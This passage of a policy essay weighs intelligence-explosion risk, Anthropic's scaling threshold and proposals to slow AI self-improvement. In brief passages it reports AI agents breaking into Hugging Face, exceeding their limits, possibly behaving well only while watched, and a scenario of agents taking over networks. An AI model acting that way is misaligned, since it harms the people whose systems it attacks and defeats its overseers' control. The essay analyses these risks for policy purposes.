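| 5% | 3.85% | 1.1% |
| 0% | 3% | 0.1% |

If both halve their probability of an explosion to 5%, Anna's total falls by less than a fifth and Ben's by almost half. Anna can therefore consider AI a serious threat without knowing whether the singularity is coming. Nearly all of Ben's concern comes from the explosion, so he can't do the same. He may be right to worry about a 2% risk, but he should mostly stop worrying if someone convinces him that an explosion is impossible.

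Anna's position fails if the reasons for her 3% depend on an explosion after all. If she is thinking of a single AI that suddenly dominates the world, she has counted the same danger twice. She should be able to name a slower danger, such as a biological attack, and explain how it could become a catastrophe.

She also has to use the same definitions throughout. If "explosion" means infinite capability, its probability is close to zero, but then a tenfold acceleration counts as "no explosion" and 3% may be much too low. "Catastrophe" must also mean the same thing in both halves of the sum. If it means extinction in one half and a very bad cyberattack in the other, she is adding the probabilities of different events.

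Not knowing the probability of an explosion is no reason to treat it as zero. Suppose Anna finds 2% and 18% equally plausible. The average is 10%, so her total is still 4.7%.

### Acting on a small or unclear probability

The usual argument for acting on a small risk rests on expected value, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose a government will spend $10 million to prevent one death. Preventing a catastrophe that would kill a million people is then worth $10 trillion, and a reporting rule that costs $100 million is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000.

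Critics compare this reasoning to "Pascal's mugging". In Bostrom's version of the story, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, and promises to use magical powers to bring him many times the money the next day. Pascal is almost sure the mugger is lying. But however small a probability Pascal gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward big enough to make up for it.

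Some arguments about AI do work like the mugger's. If someone puts the risk at one in a trillion but says we should act because trillions of future people are at stake, we should reject the argument. At such odds, we also can't tell whether a safety measure is more likely to prevent the catastrophe or to cause it. The argument for the reporting rule is different because it needs only a million deaths and a risk estimate that evidence can raise or lower. Anna's 4.7% and Ben's 2% are both far higher than the probabilities the mugger relies on.

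Another objection is that their numbers are invented. No record of past intelligence explosions supports the 10% or the 20%, and multiplying guesses can make them look like measurements. One response is precaution, which doesn't require a number. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. That is sensible, but we can't tell whether a measure is cost-effective without some idea of the risk. A stricter version would ban a technology until its makers prove it safe. But a less careful country might then build it first, so nobody can prove that the ban is safe either, and the rule contradicts itself.

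A better response is to ask how much a measure would have to reduce the risk to be worth its cost. The reporting rule has to reduce the risk by only one chance in 100,000, so people can support it whether they put the risk at 1% or 5%. A slowdown that cost $500 billion would have to reduce the same risk by five percentage points, which is more than the total risk Anna estimated. The objection that the probabilities are invented is therefore serious only for expensive measures.

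Another reason to act early is that some mistakes may be irreversible. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some opportunities to make good decisions will close early, so people can't leave every problem to a future superintelligence. A government can end a slowdown that turns out to be unnecessary, but it may not be able to regain control of AI.

Yet deaths caused by delaying a cure are also irreversible. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Suppose a one-year slowdown delays cures that would have saved 5 million people. If a catastrophe would kill 100 million, the slowdown has to reduce its probability by five percentage points to save as many lives as the delay loses. If it would kill all 8 billion people, a reduction of about 0.06 points is enough. The case for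 a general slowdown therefore depends heavily on how bad the catastrophe would be. A limit on automated AI research alone would delay cures less, because doctors and drug companies could keep using existing models, though they would have to wait longer for better ones.

The last argument for acting early is that there may be no time later. Chan and colleagues expect progress during an explosion to outpace normal policymaking. If AI progresses ten times as fast as it does now, a law that takes two years to pass arrives after twenty years' worth of progress at today's rate. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree.

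The danger is that governments will abuse emergency powers. Chan and colleagues themselves warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except a favoured one. Companies might also benefit from such rules. In June 2026 Amodei proposed letting governments block dangerous AI deployments, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance.

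This is a strong objection to broad powers that officials can use as they like, but it is also a reason to write the law early. A government caught unprepared will probably take broad powers in a hurry. A law written in advance can define what evidence activates the powers, let a court review their use, and set an expiry date.

### What research can settle and what it can't

Some of the uncertainty comes from facts that somebody already knows or could find out. AI companies know how they divide their research spending and how long their training runs take. They could test whether small experiments predict what works in large models. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress should subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. A subpoena could let legislators see the evidence that the company removed from METR's assessment.

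Other questions will stay open until we see what happens. An experiment can show what happens when a company doubles its AI labour, but not what would happen if it had a thousand times as much, from far more capable systems. Nobody can measure in advance where progress will level off, or predict how a rival government would react to a sudden American lead. Nor can anyone safely test whether an AI far more capable than its examiners would keep behaving well once it no longer had to.

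Waiting for more research makes sense only if the research can answer the question before a decision is due. For other questions, governments and companies can decide in advance what they will do if certain signs appear.

### Which measures depend on an explosion

Chan and colleagues give governments three priorities: finding out how far companies have automated AI research, developing ways to steer and limit an intelligence explosion, and preparing society for its effects. Some of their proposals would be useful even to someone who considers an explosion impossible. The table starts with the measures whose usefulness depends least on an explosion happening.

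| Measure | Use without an explosion | What an explosion adds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reports and outside audits | Reveal accidents and careless use inside companies | Early warning that progress is accelerating |
| Defences against biological and cyber attack | Protect against today's attackers as well | New threats arrive before defences are ready |
| Isolated computers for testing AI agents | Prevent break-ins like the one at Hugging Face | An escaped system could do much more harm |
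| Limits on how governments use AI | Protect citizens during slow automation too | One group could gain power too fast for courts to react |
| Emergency plans and war games | Help with a large cyberattack or sudden job losses | Officials would have weeks instead of years to decide |
| Ways to verify an agreement to slow down | Useful only if countries want such an agreement | Countries would need them at once |
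| Limits on the pace of automated AI research | Give defenders some extra time | The main reason to have them |

A person who gives an intelligence explosion a 1% chance has good reason to support the measures near the top. The reports that Chan and colleagues want would cover the share of research contributions that AI makes, the growth of algorithmic efficiency, and AI incidents inside the company. Auditors could also work at the companies permanently, as government inspectors do at American nuclear power plants.

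Existing laws don't do this well. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. But Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report. Voluntary commitments go further in some ways. Reuters reports that six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September.

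Limits on the pace of research are much harder to justify to someone who doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen. If progress won't accelerate by itself, a limit may hold back a lot of useful research and prevent little harm. Chan and colleagues suggest preparing such limits now, including a way to pause particular research jobs in a data centre, and using them only if the evidence justifies it. That requires deciding beforehand what evidence would be enough.

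### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, contains a threshold of this kind. One way to cross it is to have models that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate it sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the research. The rate must also be twice what the company would otherwise expect.
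- Automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause, so that a continuation of the trend would probably bring even greater acceleration.

In the policy's example, computing and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, so models' effective computing grows ninefold. At twice that rate, two years' progress would happen in one, and effective computing would grow 81-fold.

After crossing the threshold, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems. It also plans ambitious security research, regular tests of its models' behaviour and risk reports that outsiders review. These measures concern security and oversight, not the pace of research. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached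 the next level of capability. Anthropic substantially changed the policy in February 2026 and now argues that if one company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That problem is real when rivals are close behind, but every company can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none will pause.

People disagree about whether Anthropic crossed the threshold in 2026. In August the company told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, the company considered a doubling plausible in the unpublished version of its report, although it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed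 the early warning threshold. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra concluded from METR's work that it already had.

These positions are closer than they sound. METR's main estimate for October, 1.9 times the old pace, is too uncertain to show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The policy requires only that Anthropic "observe or expect" a doubling and that automation be a plausible cause. On that wording, Cotra's reading seems better for October, though less clearly for July. One reason for doubt is that Anthropic's progress was fairly slow for a time before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger.

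The difference between 1.9 and 2 hardly changes the danger, but it matters because Anthropic measures its own progress, judges whether it has crossed its own threshold and decides how much of the evidence to publish. An early warning should go off when a crossing is plausible, since a false alarm leads to some extra monitoring, while a missed crossing could do far more harm. Anthropic says in its policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding consequences may be sensible, and a threshold of 1.5 would have led to an argument months sooner.

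### Calls to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic asked AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely could have signed too, because the employees asked only for the ability to slow down.

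In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling on companies to slow the improvement of their models now, for two reasons. One was that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The other was the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents, equally badly behaved but more capable, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

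Only the first of these reasons is about self-improvement. Someone who rejects the singularity hypothesis can still fear uncontrolled agents, but Amodei's short deadline depends on continued fast progress.

Amodei proposed three steps: giving permanent outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman was among those who supported a voluntary slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

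A slowdown is only useful if people use the time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Today's models do show such behaviour, and he believes one or two extra years of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good reason to slow down later rather than earlier, but the right moment is hard to choose because the most informative models are also the closest to being dangerous.

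On November 30, Amodei made the proposal more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable but asks for a law with speed limits on self-improvement. Meanwhile, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that this wait could become longer over time. According to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

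In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström finds 14 days absurdly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to become critically dangerous. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra time Amodei wanted in September. Even these totals overstate the delay, because the company can keep using its older models for research while it waits.

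The objection that the wait is too short is correct, but the design is sensible. A waiting period sets a minimum length for each turn of the self-improvement loop, so it hardly matters while a turn takes several months. If turns shrank to a few days, a 14-day wait would limit the company to 26 a year. The rule would therefore slow research most during an intelligence explosion and very little otherwise. To be much use, the wait would have to be longer and apply to Anthropic's rivals too. Congress had passed no such law by early December.

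### Signs to watch for

The table lists observations that should change one of the probabilities in the formula. No single row is decisive.

| What to watch | Raises the probability | Lowers the probability | Which probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency while staff and chips grow at their usual rate | It keeps getting faster | It levels off | Explosion |
| Effect of more AI labour | Software progress speeds up along with researchers | Researchers speed up but software progress hardly does | Explosion |
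| Experiments | Small ones predict what works in the largest models | Only nearly full-sized ones do | Explosion |
| Choice of research directions | Experts rate AI's choices as highly as their colleagues' | People still make the choices after AI does everything else | Explosion |
| Time needed to train a leading model | Falls from months to weeks | Stays at about three months | Explosion |
| The leading company's advantage | Grows to a year or more | Stays at a few months | Catastrophe given explosion |
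| Bad goals that researchers plant in a model as a test | Auditors miss them | Auditors find them reliably | Catastrophe in either case |
| AI agents that exceed their limits | Incidents get worse as models improve | Incidents become rare | Catastrophe in either case |
| Time to repair software and deliver vaccines | Stays the same while attacks get faster | Falls as quickly as attacks speed up | Catastrophe in either case |

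A sign that automation will come sooner is a weaker sign that an explosion will follow, though people often treat it as equally strong evidence for both. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that METR's findings made him much more confident that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. Continued acceleration also depends on the rest of the feedback loop, especially on how much extra research labour can achieve with a limited number of chips.

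Davidson thinks Anthropic's doubled pace is strong evidence about labour and weaker evidence about chips. It still counts against the most severe bottlenecks. If unlimited labour could only double software progress, and software accounts for half of all progress, Anthropic could have reached at most 1.5 times its old pace. A milder bottleneck could still appear later. Davidson also warns that if AI did not cause the speed-up, AI progress may have become easier, which would itself make an explosion more likely.

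How far a sign should change an estimate depends on how likely that sign would be if there were no explosion. Suppose Anna, who starts at 10%, learns that the speed of progress has doubled again. If she thinks this had a 60% chance of happening if an explosion is coming and a 20% chance otherwise, she should move to 25%. If she thinks the second chance was 50%, she should move only to about 12%. Mowshowitz hardly changed his view after METR's assessment because he had expected a result like it, but it surprised many people, including METR's own team. It helps to write down both chances before the result arrives, because afterwards almost any result can seem to fit what we already believed.

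Watching only public releases is another mistake. A company can use a new model in its own research before releasing it, so a few months without new releases are weak evidence that progress inside the company is slow.

Deliberate delays can also look like natural limits. Anthropic has put off training its next model from November to January, so its progress may seem to level off early in 2027. It would be wrong to take this as proof that ideas were running out, or to take the burst of progress after a delay as the start of an explosion.

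Finally, people often change one probability and forget to update the others. Suppose that by the end of 2027 Anna has lowered her probability of an explosion from 10% to 2%, because a shortage of chips has stopped progress from accelerating. During the same year, AI agents have broken into several power companies, so she has raised her probability of a catastrophe without an explosion from 3% to 5%. Her total probability of a catastrophe is now 5.3%, which is higher than when she started, even though she thinks an explosion is much less likely.
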